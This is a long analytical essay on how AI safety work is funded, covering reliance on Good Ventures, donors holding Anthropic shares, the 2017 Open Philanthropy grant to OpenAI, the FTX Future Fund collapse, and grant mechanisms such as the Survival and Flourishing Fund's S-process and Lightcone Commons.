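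The law does not explain every funding gap. A discussion under *Stop donating to AI safety research* points out that several advocacy groups, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Palisade, are ordinary charities that foundations can support. If funders turned these groups down more often than research charities of similar quality, preference would be a better explanation than law. None of the five funders appears to have published the acceptance rates needed to check this.

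### Newcomers and organisations with one main funder

Scarce staff time probably hurts newcomers more than deference does. A grantmaker responsible for $20 million a year would have to make 400 grants of $50,000 to spend it, which is more than one every working day. It is much easier to make a few large grants to organisations the grantmaker already knows. Coefficient recently paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly so that staff could spend more time looking for founders for projects they had designed. That may well produce better projects, but it leaves people unknown to grantmakers with one fewer way to seek funding.

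Green-Lowe cites Soren Messner-Zidell, a senior director at the Brookings Institution with more than 15 years in public advocacy. He discussed an AI safety communications project with Open Philanthropy for several weeks before it turned him down without a detailed explanation. His experience elsewhere was not enough, but we can't conclude from one refusal that an insider would have succeeded with the same plan. Other outsiders have done well. MATS began as a student side project, and BlueDot's small grants now help people without a track record get started.

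Personal ties make it harder to tell whether newcomers get a fair hearing. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in 2016 that it was sometimes hard to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund said that its managers usually would definitely recuse themselves over a romantic relationship, would probably do so over a close friendship, and would only disclose most other ties. Stricter rules would remove some bias, but in a small field they would also exclude the people who know an applicant's work best.

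Organisations already inside the network risk depending too heavily on one funder. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote in early 2025 that many AI safety groups got around 80% of their budget from Good Ventures. A group that lost this support would have about a fifth of its budget left, whereas a group with four equal funders would keep three-quarters after losing one, and could disagree with any of them at less risk. Good Ventures' 2024 cuts were small as a share of its own giving but could amount to most of an affected grantee's income.

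Lightcone's experience shows how dependence on a large funder can hinder attempts to reduce that dependence. Habryka says that Open Philanthropy stopped funding all of Lightcone's work except the website LessWrong, and that this was a large part of why he gave up Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to bring new donors into the field. Moskovitz replied that he too wanted more funders, and he accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, questioned the complaint because Jaan Tallinn was the programme's main donor and it seemed natural for him to cover its costs. Habryka agreed that Open Philanthropy's decision was not crazy.

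Muehlhauser lists several reasons why a group that Coefficient rates highly may still need money. The group may be trying to diversify its funders, its next project may fall just below the bar for new spending, or its request may be waiting for someone to read it. A donor can ask the group which of these applies and learn whether the funding gap is a bad sign about the group.

### Donors who hold Anthropic shares

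The money expected from Anthropic's founders and staff could reduce the field's dependence on Moskovitz. Some critics of the company fear that one dominant outlook will simply replace another. They argue that people who chose to work at Anthropic tend to believe that technical research can make very powerful AI safe and that building advanced models helps with that research. If such donors come to supply most of the money, groups that want to halt AI development or turn the public against the industry could be unable to get funding, and researchers might avoid criticising the company.

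The donors also have a financial interest in Anthropic, even if they plan to give everything away. At $95 a share, the employees' pledges and the company's match come to about $76 billion. A law that cut Anthropic's value by 10% would reduce that by $7.6 billion, around four times what funders expect to spend on AI safety in 2026. A sincere altruist could conclude that the law would do more harm than good because charities would lose so much. Selling the shares would remove this reason without changing what the donors believe about AI.

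A writer who had called for more independent grantmakers agreed with her critics that the money would go overwhelmingly to technical research. She still thought the research worth funding, even if nobody knows whether the problem is solvable, and urged other donors to move their gifts to lobbying groups. Her plan would work if the new money freed older funders to support something else. Good Ventures can make only part of that shift because of the limits on foundations, so much would depend on individuals who give outside the tax-deductible system.

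Conflicts of this kind date back at least to Anthropic's early years, when Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in the company. The two donors do not seem to have silenced everyone they pay. Muehlhauser posted a collection of public criticisms of leading AI companies by Open Philanthropy's staff and grantees, though he had to withdraw two entries because Open Philanthropy had never funded the publication they involved. The collection shows that grantees can speak out, but because it is a convenience sample, it can't show how many hold back.

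Advisers can narrow the choice further. Habryka thinks that people in effective altruism recommend Longview to Anthropic staff more warmly than they should, because they fear the money will otherwise reach no charity. He expects many of these donors to feel burned within a year or two, once they discover that advisers never showed them grants that might have seemed strange or upset another funder. He is promoting a rival way to give, so he gains if donors distrust advisers. Donors can check for such omissions by asking an adviser which projects it seriously considered but did not present, and why it left out each one.

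## Two cases: the 2017 OpenAI grant and the FTX Future Fund

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory. As part of the agreement, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, took charge of overseeing its safety and governance work. Ben Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee, calculated in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

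### Why Open Philanthropy wanted the seat

OpenAI had asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing the partnership. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that it expected most of the benefit to come from working closely with OpenAI, and less from the $10 million a year it would give. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

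Open Philanthropy's case for the grant depended on a forecast that, if AI capable of transforming society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also found planning ten years ahead very hard, so it preferred a close relationship with an important laboratory to any single line of research. It was willing to pay a lot for a fairly small chance of a very large effect.

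Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two laboratories that best met its criteria, and relied heavily on its technical advisers for this view. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers who lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this. It had also consulted safety organisations and other AI laboratories, but it did not report what they thought. Readers could see that some of the expert support might have come from inside OpenAI, but they could not tell how strong the case would have been without that support.

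Good Ventures described the grant on its website in almost the same words as Open Philanthropy, so anyone who read both descriptions had seen only one assessment.

### A fund for small donors, run by the same staff

EA Funds opened a month before the OpenAI announcement. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Introducing the EA Funds* named three people from GiveWell or Open Philanthropy to manage four funds. Elie Hassenfeld took global health and Lewis Bollard took animal welfare. Nick Beckstead took both the long-term future and movement-building, although he was a trustee of the Centre, which could receive money from the movement-building fund.

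The Centre said it chose these managers because it respected their organisations' evaluations more than any others, and because they would know which gaps Open Philanthropy was going to leave. At worst, a donation would add to Open Philanthropy's own spending, which the Centre still considered a great outcome. The Centre's *EA Funds beta launch* quoted a commenter called Larks, who thought giving to the funds was basically equivalent to giving GiveWell or Open Philanthropy money restricted to one cause.

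The first grants partly supported Larks's argument. Hassenfeld sent everything in the global health fund to the Against Malaria Foundation, which GiveWell already recommended, so donors had added an intermediary without changing where their money went. Beckstead gave $14,838, all that the long-term fund then held, to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which provides support services to researchers. He knew its founder, thought the idea was sensible and expected to be able to check in a year or two how useful it had been. He did not look much into whether someone else would have funded it, partly because he believed other likely supporters would use their money relatively wisely.

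Seven weeks after the launch, 403 donors had given $672,925, more than a third of it from one person. EA Funds' *Update on Effective Altruism Funds* (2017) also admitted mistakes in promoting the funds. Giving What We Can's website had recommended them during the project's three-month trial without linking to the arguments for them. The update described feedback from the community as positive, and its author later added a note that readers disputed this.

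Some of the criticism was about Beckstead's record. When a staff member said it was strong, a commenter replied that the case for him seemed "entirely speculative" and rested on shared values and judgement. Another commenter, who raised money for projects, had noticed donors moving to the funds. The move saved everyone time, but it left applicants whom the managers turned down with nobody else to ask for money. EA Funds later gave three of the four funds to committees, and conceded that it had chosen earlier managers in a "somewhat ad hoc" way.

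### Hoffman's argument

Hoffman responded to both events in April 2017 with *Effective Altruism is self-recommending*. He compared the movement to a confidence game, in which someone uses the trust they already have to gain more, and complained that nobody had checked whether the original trust was deserved. He did not accuse anyone of fraud, and he thought such arrangements could be harmless, as he believed the American state pension system was.

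Hoffman began with GiveWell, which had earned its reputation by reviewing charities in unusual detail. It used randomised trials to predict how much good a charity would do and confirmed that the charity was delivering its programme. But as far as he could tell, GiveWell had never checked whether its predictions came true. It tracked its own impact through visits to its website and the money it moved to charities, both of which depend on how much people trust GiveWell.

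Hoffman's example was VillageReach, which improved vaccine logistics in Mozambique. GiveWell had rated it the best charity for much of 2009 to 2011 and estimated that it could save a life for $1,000. GiveWell later doubted that estimate and found problems with the charity's expansion, but it still included the more than $2 million it had sent to VillageReach in its total. Hoffman thought money sent on a mistaken recommendation should count as a cost.

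According to Hoffman, GiveWell then used this unverified reputation to support work that was harder to check. Its staff built Open Philanthropy, which helped design speculative projects as well as choosing among existing charities. With the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy went further and bought a say in how someone else's organisation was run, which implied that its judgement was better than that of the people in charge. EA Funds then invited the public to trust the same staff. Donors who had joined because they could examine evidence about helping the poor were now supposed to rely on people vouched for by others they trusted.

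A donor should carry over only part of this trust. Suppose GiveWell's reviews make a donor 90% confident that a team has good judgement about health charities, compared with 50% for a team the donor knows nothing about. If there is an even chance that the same skill applies to AI grants, and the donor would otherwise return to 50%, the donor should be 70% confident in the team's AI grants. If there is also only an even chance that skill at choosing grants carries over to steering a laboratory, the donor should be 60% confident that the team can do that well, which is still more than for an unknown team but much less than the original 90%.

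Money moved adds little to any of these figures, because gifts that people make on the strength of GiveWell's reputation only repeat it.

### How long the checks took

GiveWell had once arranged for outsiders to review its research. GiveWell (2021) lists 25 completed reviews, at least 13 of them by its own volunteers. In a more demanding test, the development economist Tobias Pfutze spent ten hours choosing a charity, using GiveWell's research and whatever else he found useful. GiveWell paid him by donating to the charity he chose.

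GiveWell's *External evaluation of our research* (2013) explained why it had stopped seeking formal external reviews. Few people were qualified, the best development economists were busy or had ties to the charities concerned, and paying reviewers might bias them in GiveWell's favour. Donors and scholars were also scrutinising its work more closely than before, unprompted. GiveWell said it intended to resume formal reviews eventually. Four years later, Hoffman invited readers to judge that promise, and GiveWell was still not seeking reviews in December 2021.

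Later, in 2023, Giving What We Can began evaluating evaluators, and GiveWell staff tried to find faults in the case for their own four top charities. The staff found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work, according to *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (Clark, 2025). They thought that fixing these might add $5–40 million of grants in 2024 and remove a similar amount, out of about $325 million. When GiveWell published its first two reviews of past grants in July 2025, a staff member confirmed that it had reviewed charities' performance before but had never formally evaluated its own grants, a gap Hoffman had correctly identified eight years earlier.

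Hoffman had also criticised GiveWell's handling of the evidence on bednets. The Against Malaria Foundation had collected figures on malaria cases where it distributed nets, but the data were poor and GiveWell did not analyse them closely. Hoffman thought GiveWell had given up on finding out whether the nets worked. A commenter on the EA Forum, where he reposted *Effective altruism is self-recommending*, called this unfair, arguing that malaria can rise or fall for many other reasons, so a crude before-and-after comparison should not outweigh randomised trials. Hoffman replied that an intervention receiving so much money should be tested repeatedly, and that nobody had calculated whether the data were too noisy.

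GiveWell ran a better test in 2026, for a 2023 grant in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Net campaigns had reached provinces at different times, so researchers could compare children born just before a campaign with those born just after. GiveWell had predicted that the nets would cut child mortality by around 25%, and the result was very close. The commenter was right to defend the original forecast, but Hoffman was also right that a useful check was possible, since GiveWell said the data had been available earlier and it had mostly lacked the staff to use them.

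### Which parts of the argument survive

The best reply to Hoffman was that people can judge reasoning before they see results. GiveWell published its analysis, so readers could decide whether GiveWell was likely to choose better than they would. This works only if readers actually judge the analysis. Hoffman said in 2019 that people were often surprised to learn what GiveWell had never checked. A later commenter agreed that many had assumed somebody in a community of careful people must have reviewed the work.

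That commenter had also recruited staff for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, from 2017 to 2020. The institute's research was secret, and the commenter could not have assessed it anyway. Instead, they relied on the philosophical writing of its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, which they had read and found exceptionally good. They later wished they had been more conscious of how much they were deferring, but did not regret the choice overall. The account is honest and the deference was reasonable. The weak point was inferring the quality of a technical research programme from the quality of the philosophy, because the commenter could not test that inference.

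Another commenter thought Hoffman's argument applied poorly to Good Ventures, comparing donors to diners who may first visit a restaurant because of its reviews but go back because of the food. Moskovitz and Tuna could question Open Philanthropy's staff directly, and had spent only a small part of their fortune. Hoffman answered that diners know at once whether a meal was good, while donors may never find out whether a grant was. Good Ventures had much better evidence than the small donors who gave through EA Funds, so Hoffman's criticism is stronger against the funds than against Open Philanthropy.

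If "results" means fewer catastrophes, Hoffman's advice to wait for results before extending more trust would prevent anyone from funding work on existential risk. A prediction based on a project's plans and staff is sometimes the only evidence available, and making one is not a confidence game. But a funder can meet Hoffman's other demands without seeing the final outcome. It can avoid counting money moved as an achievement, avoid using its record in global health to advertise AI grants, and check the steps along the way.

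Open Philanthropy intended to judge the OpenAI grant by whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory and whether the two organisations agreed on the main risks. It planned informal reviews every year and, if it considered renewing the grant, a deeper one after three years. Someone could have answered these questions by 2020, at least in outline, but Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published any of the reviews.

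### What became of the board seat

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, after Dario and Daniela Amodei had left the company and co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days and Toner lost her seat. The directors had the formal authority to remove him, but the staff had the real authority because they could quit en masse.

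OpenAI restructured in October 2025 with the approval of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its nonprofit parent now holds 26% of the business, a stake worth about $130 billion according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*. Some leaders in philanthropy question the nonprofit's independence.

Open Philanthropy's forecast about OpenAI's importance was therefore excellent. It is much less clear whether the seat gave it useful influence. Karnofsky's supporters say he made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged other leaders to spend time on them. One forum user recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to good changes but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing them. Readers of that comment get her conclusion third-hand, without any evidence they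 can examine.

People also disagree about whether the money did harm by speeding up AI development. A defender who had gone through messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky was certain that OpenAI would have started anyway. The defender argued that without the grant, OpenAI would probably have turned to investors sooner, so the grant may even have slowed it down. A critic answered that such research depends partly on luck, and that more money lets a laboratory run more experiments and improves its chance of a breakthrough before it has to raise funds again.

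Hoffman treated $30 million as a token sum compared with the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders and backers had pledged. He concluded that OpenAI was mainly getting the approval of a respected safety funder. But OpenAI said in 2024 that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. On those figures, Open Philanthropy supplied roughly a fifth of the donations. The money mattered more than Hoffman thought, which makes his account of the deal less convincing but strengthens the worry about acceleration.

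### The FTX Future Fund

In the last part of *GiveWell*, a series on Moskovitz and Tuna's giving, Hoffman also warned them against only partly trusting their advisers. Car owners who stand over a mechanic may feel in control without improving the repair, and advisers who need approval for each grant will propose grants they can persuade the donors to approve. He thought it better to hire the advisers outright, give them an unrestricted sum, or keep the money and spend it some other way.

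Five years later a new funder gave many people that kind of freedom. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. It planned to distribute between $100 million and $1 billion by the end of the year, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund*. Beckstead, who had managed two of the original EA Funds, ran it with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, William MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan.

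Staff at the FTX Future Fund doubted that a large funder would always hear about the best projects. *Announcing the Future Fund's regranting program* (FTX Future Fund, 2022) describes an initial group of 21 part-time regrantors, who each typically had between $250,000 and a few million dollars to give away within about six months. The fund also took open applications. In its first public update, the FTX Future Fund (2022) said its main objective for the year was to test these funding models.

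The Future Fund moved very fast, committing more than $1 million a day. By 1 September its staff had committed over $160 million and its regrantors over $50 million, according to the fund's own figures, reported in ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022). Regrantors could act on direct evidence about people they knew, which left fewer intermediaries between the money and the project. But the design offered no protection if something was wrong with the money.

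In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the exchange could not pay. Bankman-Fried had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, use the customers' money. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund probably could not honour many of its commitments, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

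### Who had been warned, and who relied on whom

Grantees relied on the Future Fund's staff, whom they could talk to, and the staff relied on FTX. Everyone could be reassured by the professional investors who had valued the exchange at $32 billion in January 2022, and would naturally assume that those investors had examined the accounts. John Ray, who took over FTX to manage the bankruptcy, told the court that he had never seen corporate controls fail so completely. If the investors had missed this or accepted it, their investment was poor evidence that FTX was sound, and the people who relied on them had no better evidence of their own.

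Some people did have grounds for doubt. In March 2023 Time magazine reported that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned leaders of effective altruism, including MacAskill, from 2018. The colleagues had described him as dishonest and as a negligent manager of Alameda. MacAskill declined to answer Time's detailed questions while an investigation was under way. A law firm hired by Effective Ventures, where MacAskill and Beckstead had been trustees, later found no evidence that anyone at the organisation had known about the fraud.

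These accounts are compatible. The earliest warnings could not have been about FTX's deposits, because the exchange opened only in 2019. People could have heard that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy without suspecting that he would take customers' money.

Suppose 2% of very large donors are committing serious fraud, and a warning about a donor's honesty is five times as likely if the donor is one of them. One warning should raise the probability of fraud to about 9%. Two independent warnings should raise it to about 34%, but two people repeating the same former colleague's story should still leave it near 9%. A charity could reasonably accept a grant at that level of risk, especially if the money would do a lot of good. It would be harder to defend hiring staff who would be paid from a promised second instalment.

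Most grantees had probably heard no warning, and they could not have audited a cryptocurrency exchange. A shared investigation might have been affordable, since even $1 million would have been less than half a per cent of the money committed by September. The investigation might well have failed, because FTX could have refused to cooperate or shown false accounts, as it did to others. But a refusal would have been informative, and the fund's staff were in a much better position to ask than any grantee.

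### What happened to the grantees

The Future Fund paid out much less than it had promised. The EA Forum's entry on the fund puts its grants at around $100 million, while one reader who added up the fund's public lists got $132.7 million. Neither figure is directly comparable with the $210 million in commitments, which included investments. Some organisations and individuals had planned their work around money that never came. Open Philanthropy invited affected grantees to apply to it instead, which helped some of them survive but also made the field more dependent on Moskovitz.

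Grantees who had received their money could also have to return it. American bankruptcy law lets an estate recover certain payments that an insolvent company made in the two years before it failed, if the company received nothing of similar value in return. These recoveries, known as clawbacks, can easily apply to charitable gifts, even when the charity acted in good faith and has already spent the money. In December 2023 Effective Ventures agreed to pay the FTX estate about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

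Grantees can ask for the whole grant in advance to guard against a donor who stops paying, but this doesn't protect them from clawbacks by a bankruptcy estate. Reserves and other funders protect against both, but the small, new organisations that regranting was meant to find are the least likely to have them.

### Comparing two kinds of mistake

The difficult question about the OpenAI grant was whether Open Philanthropy's judgement was good. Open Philanthropy disclosed its reasons and personal ties in 2017, and well-informed people still disagree about whether it chose well. More disclosure about Karnofsky's work on the board would help, but nobody can observe how OpenAI would have developed without him.

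The uncertainty about FTX was of another kind, because someone with access to the true accounts could have found out whether the deposits were there. Deference failed because so many people thought that checking was someone else's job. Even a regrantor who investigated an applicant very well could promise money that belonged to other people.

Personal closeness also had different effects in the two cases. Karnofsky's friendships with OpenAI researchers may have biased him, but they also gave him information about the laboratory that an outsider would not have had. Bankman-Fried's ties to effective altruism seem to have brought him trust without giving most grantees any information about his finances. Shared values are a reason to believe that a donor wants good projects to succeed, but they are little evidence of whether the donor is solvent.

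Hindsight distorts both cases. In 2017 OpenAI was a small laboratory among several, and most people who read about the grant could not have known how much would depend on OpenAI's governance. The warnings about Bankman-Fried were complaints from people who had left a firm after a bitter dispute, though they now look like predictions of a crime. Nobody keeps a list of similar complaints about founders who turned out to be honest. The fair test is whether people responded sensibly to what they knew at the time, for example by passing a warning on to people about to depend on the donor.

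Donors cannot estimate how often intermediaries fail from these two cases. Both are famous because of what happened later, so they are a biased sample, just as success stories are when the failures are left out. Among enough large donors, one scandal is likely even if nearly all of them are honest. The two cases are also not independent, since Beckstead held senior positions at Open Philanthropy, EA Funds and the FTX Foundation. To estimate a failure rate, a researcher would have to list the field's large grants and donors before knowing how they turned out, and then follow all of them.

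## Trials of other ways to allocate the money

Some funders have tried to improve the procedure for turning judgements into grants, rather than look for better people to make the judgements. The longest-running trial is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process.

### The S-process in a small example

A recommender draws a curve for each project, showing how the value of an extra dollar falls as the project gets more money. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and has been a recommender in four rounds, explains in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that participants then take turns giving money to whichever project they value most at that point. The funder also draws a curve for each recommender, showing how much it is worth to give that recommender another dollar to allocate (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*).

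In this example, two recommenders, Ana and Ben, evaluate three projects. The table shows how much each recommender values the first, second and third million dollars given to each project.

| Project | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation lab | 10, 6, 2 | 8, 3, 1 |
| Policy group | 3, 1, 0 | 9, 7, 2 |
| Training programme | 7, 4, 1 | 2, 0, 0 |

The funder has $4 million to divide between Ana and Ben, and trusts Ana slightly more. The funder values the first, second and third million that Ana allocates at 10, 8 and 5, and those that Ben allocates at 9, 6 and 3. The four highest values are 10, 9, 8 and 6, so Ana and Ben get $2 million each.

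Ana gives her first million to the lab, which she values at 10, and Ben gives his to the policy group, which he values at 9. A second million for the lab would be worth only 6 to Ana, so she funds the training programme, which she values at 7. Ben valued the lab's first million at 8, but Ana has already provided it, so he gives the policy group a second million, which he values at 7. The policy group ends up with $2 million and the other two projects with $1 million each.

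The funder moves last, and can see what a fifth million would buy before setting the budget. That million would go through Ana, because the funder values her third million at 5 and Ben's at 3, and she would give it to the lab. The funder can then decide whether giving the lab a second million is better than keeping the money for next year. After its 2025 round, the fund simulated an extra $5 million and published the resulting recommendations for other donors.

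Funders often spend more than planned once they have seen the recommendations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* gives an estimate and a total for 11 rounds between 2019 and 2024. The total exceeded the estimate in eight of them, sometimes only narrowly, and fell short in none. The fund may have made cautious estimates, or funders may have kept finding more good projects than they expected.

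In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added a "synthetic mean" recommender, whose curve for each project is the average of all the recommenders' curves (*SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024). If the average of Ana's and Ben's curves were used to allocate the whole $4 million, the lab would get $2 million, because both like it, and the policy group only $1 million. Averaging disadvantages projects that only one recommender likes. If one of six recommenders values a project at 9 and the others at 0, its average is 1.5, but the recommender who values it can fund it alone with their own budget, as in parallel approval.

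### What the curves preserve and what they lose

A funder learns more from a curve than from a verdict. The funder in the example can see that Ben thinks the training programme is nearly worthless and can ask him why before following Ana. If a committee had just announced four grants, the funder would not have seen this disagreement.

But a single number still combines things a funder might want to know separately. Ana's 6 for the lab's second million could mean a modest benefit she is sure of or a small chance of a huge one. Mowshowitz complained that the value of a marginal dollar had to reflect many conflicting considerations, and every remedy he could see would have complicated the process further.

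The final curves are not independent judgements either, because recommenders adjust them while talking to one another. If six people end up with similar curves, the funder cannot tell from those curves whether the six agreed from the start or one persuaded the rest. The fund's software records every edit, so the edit history may show which happened.

Recommenders can also draw curves that misstate their own views. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Zach, a recommender in 2026, describes an experienced colleague whose curves implied that no applicant could do any good with money beyond $1.7 million. When Zach objected, the colleague raised some of the curves. A recommender in the same round, who thought they might be the colleague, replied that the limit had made more sense in context but agreed with the rest of Zach's criticism.

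Ana also has a reason to leave funding the lab to Ben. If she pretends the lab is worthless, she will put both of her millions into the training programme. The lab will still be unfunded on Ben's second turn, and he will fund it because he values its first million at 8 and the policy group's second at 7. The four grants are then worth 24 instead of 21 by Ana's true values, and 19 instead of 26 by Ben's.

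Mowshowitz thinks people cannot game the system this way without making it obvious, and says the fund is unusually good at shutting out those who try. That may work in a group of 12 who talk often. It would be harder to catch a recommender who sincerely expects someone else to fund the lab and so never looks at it closely.

### How much the recommenders could check in 2026

The fund planned to distribute $14–28 million in its main 2026 round through three tracks. Six recommenders worked on the main track, with $10–20 million. The other two had three recommenders and $2–4 million each. One was for projects that use AI to protect freedom and prevent concentrations of authority, and the other was for projects that empower people with little power, as Shapira (2026) explained in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*

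The round ended with $63 million in recommendations, compared with $34.33 million the year before (*SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, 2025). Even without Moskovitz's $29 million, the total was more than the fund had planned to give.

The number of proposals grew from about 120 to about 200, perhaps partly because recommenders such as Liron Shapira publicly urged people to apply. The expected workload was still 30 hours, or nine minutes per proposal if a recommender did nothing else. One task was to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and scoring each for interest, which allows 18 to 24 seconds per application. Zach thought he had not read any application in full, and said that recommenders often relied on AI-written summaries.

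Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company behind the fund, replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 proposals and divided up the deeper investigations. The official 30 hours would still allow at most 36 minutes for each proposal, though Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times as many hours. In 2026 he already knew many of the applicants but still felt short of time, and he wrote that the process was "clearly breaking down". After the smaller 2025 round, he had said in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) that he could not seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely heavily on heuristics.

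If each of the 12 recommenders spent 90 hours, three times the official figure, they allocated about $58,000 per hour of work. At Coefficient Giving, 43 grant staff working 1,800 hours a year on $1 billion would allocate about $13,000 per hour. The comparison is rough, because recommenders bring knowledge from their other work and Coefficient's staff do more than examine projects. But it suggests that the S-process saves money on evaluation partly by spending less time on it for each dollar allocated.

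Zach nevertheless judged the funding decisions moderately good. He guessed that they achieved more than half of what a better system could have done with the same money. He based this on earlier rounds because the 2026 decisions had not been made yet. He had no measurements of results.

"Speculation granters" had usually examined a proposal before the recommenders saw it. The fund gives these granters budgets, which they can use to pay for urgent projects within weeks, and they approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026. A speculation grant is also the normal way into the main round. It guarantees an application a place in all three tracks, according to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. Recommenders can admit other applications, but must then evaluate them themselves.

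This gate makes the S-process less open to unusual projects than the example suggests. A project normally needs a speculator to admit it and a recommender to fund it, though one of each is enough. A newcomer's chances therefore depend heavily on how many speculators consider the proposal. If 20% of speculators would back an unfamiliar applicant, the applicant has a 49% chance of being admitted when three consider the proposal independently and a 74% chance when six do.

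### Who could object to a grant

The fund also tried to limit the share of its money going to advocacy projects. Zach found the new eligibility policies confusing and thought they wasted recommenders' time, left applicants uncertain and could exclude good projects. The other recommender who endorsed his post had a concern of their own, but the fund had suggested they not write about it until the fund settled its policy in September.

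Survival and Flourishing Corp can refuse to help make a grant that it thinks would do more harm than good. For disputed cases in 2026, it set up a panel of nine outside organisations, all of which it had recommended for funding or worked with before. Four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. The company asked panel members to review 30 to 35 proposals and give a positive or negative opinion or abstain, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026).

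The company first told speculators and recommenders that the panel voted on grants and could veto them, when it only advised. The company blamed "internal confusion" about the panel's role, and Ashkie took responsibility. The mistake might have led recommenders not to investigate a project the panel disliked, or to assume that any project still in the round had passed a safety check.

Organisations that work alongside an applicant may know things that a part-time recommender could not learn in half an hour. They may also compete with the applicant for money or want to avoid offending a partner. To encourage candour, the company shows individual responses only to its own staff and the funders. Recommenders usually see only the totals, so if five organisations are in favour and two against, a recommender cannot tell whether the two have direct evidence of a problem or are the applicant's closest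 rivals.

### Lightcone Commons and the choice of whom to trust

Oliver Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 as a version of the S-process open to anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year. In *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), he argues that philanthropists struggle to find evaluators they can trust. Because applicants have a strong incentive to oversell themselves, many rich people delegate their giving to relatives or old friends, who are seldom excellent judges of projects. On this view, new donors need a way to find out whose judgement to trust with their money more than they need proposals.

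Habryka's solution is to let donors watch the evaluators at work. Before committing any money, a donor can read all the applications and almost all the evaluations, watch recorded debates and simulate where a gift would go. He suggests two or three hours for someone who brings their own evaluator, ten for someone choosing among evaluators they don't know, and 50 for someone who wants to pick projects directly. The engineer who gives $1 million a year could realistically spend ten hours on this. In that time, they could notice if an evaluator dodges questions, but they couldn't tell whether a confidently made technical argument is right.

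Habryka also removed several of the fund's requirements. Projects no longer need a speculation grant to compete on equal terms, and evaluators can recommend organisations that never applied. Evaluators can keep to subjects they know and don't have to attend meetings. Mowshowitz, one of the first evaluators, plans to ignore most applications outside his main interests. Specialising in this way should lead evaluators to read applications more closely, but nobody may closely read an application in an area that no evaluator covers. Participants cannot block each other's grants, so the platform has no equivalent of the fund's review for harm, although the platform itself can refuse to process a payment.

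Participants who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their budgets, which weakens the incentive to leave a project for others to fund. If Ana and Ben each have $2 million and are honest, they share the lab's first million. Ana then funds the training programme and gives her last $500,000 to the lab, while Ben spends the rest of his money on the policy group. Ana values this outcome at 23.5. If she hides her interest in the lab, she gets an outcome she values at 24, so dishonesty gains her 0.5 instead of 3.

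Evaluators' pay creates another incentive. On Lightcone Commons, they receive 2% of what donors direct through them, or $20,000 per million dollars, and nothing for convincing donors that a round contains little worth funding. Lightspeed Grants, Habryka's earlier programme, paid five evaluators a flat $20,000 each. Donors could correct for this incentive by asking each evaluator at what point they would stop spending. The platform charges a further 3%, and the total fee of 5% is small if the evaluators are much better judges than the donor.

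Donors may also mistake skill in debate for good judgement. Future rounds will let evaluators see earlier comments on returning applicants, which could help if the comments contain predictions. A record of mostly correct predictions, such as a 2026 comment that a team would hire three researchers within a year, would give donors a better reason to trust an evaluator than a lively recording would.

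#### Familiar money and familiar judges

Habryka's tentative list of first-round funders totals about $24 million. Tallinn offered $10 million if others gave as much, and Moskovitz about $5 million, so the two accounted for 62% of that. Habryka expected the round to distribute $15–25 million, but by November Manifund's bulletin listed an expected total of $45 million for the platform.

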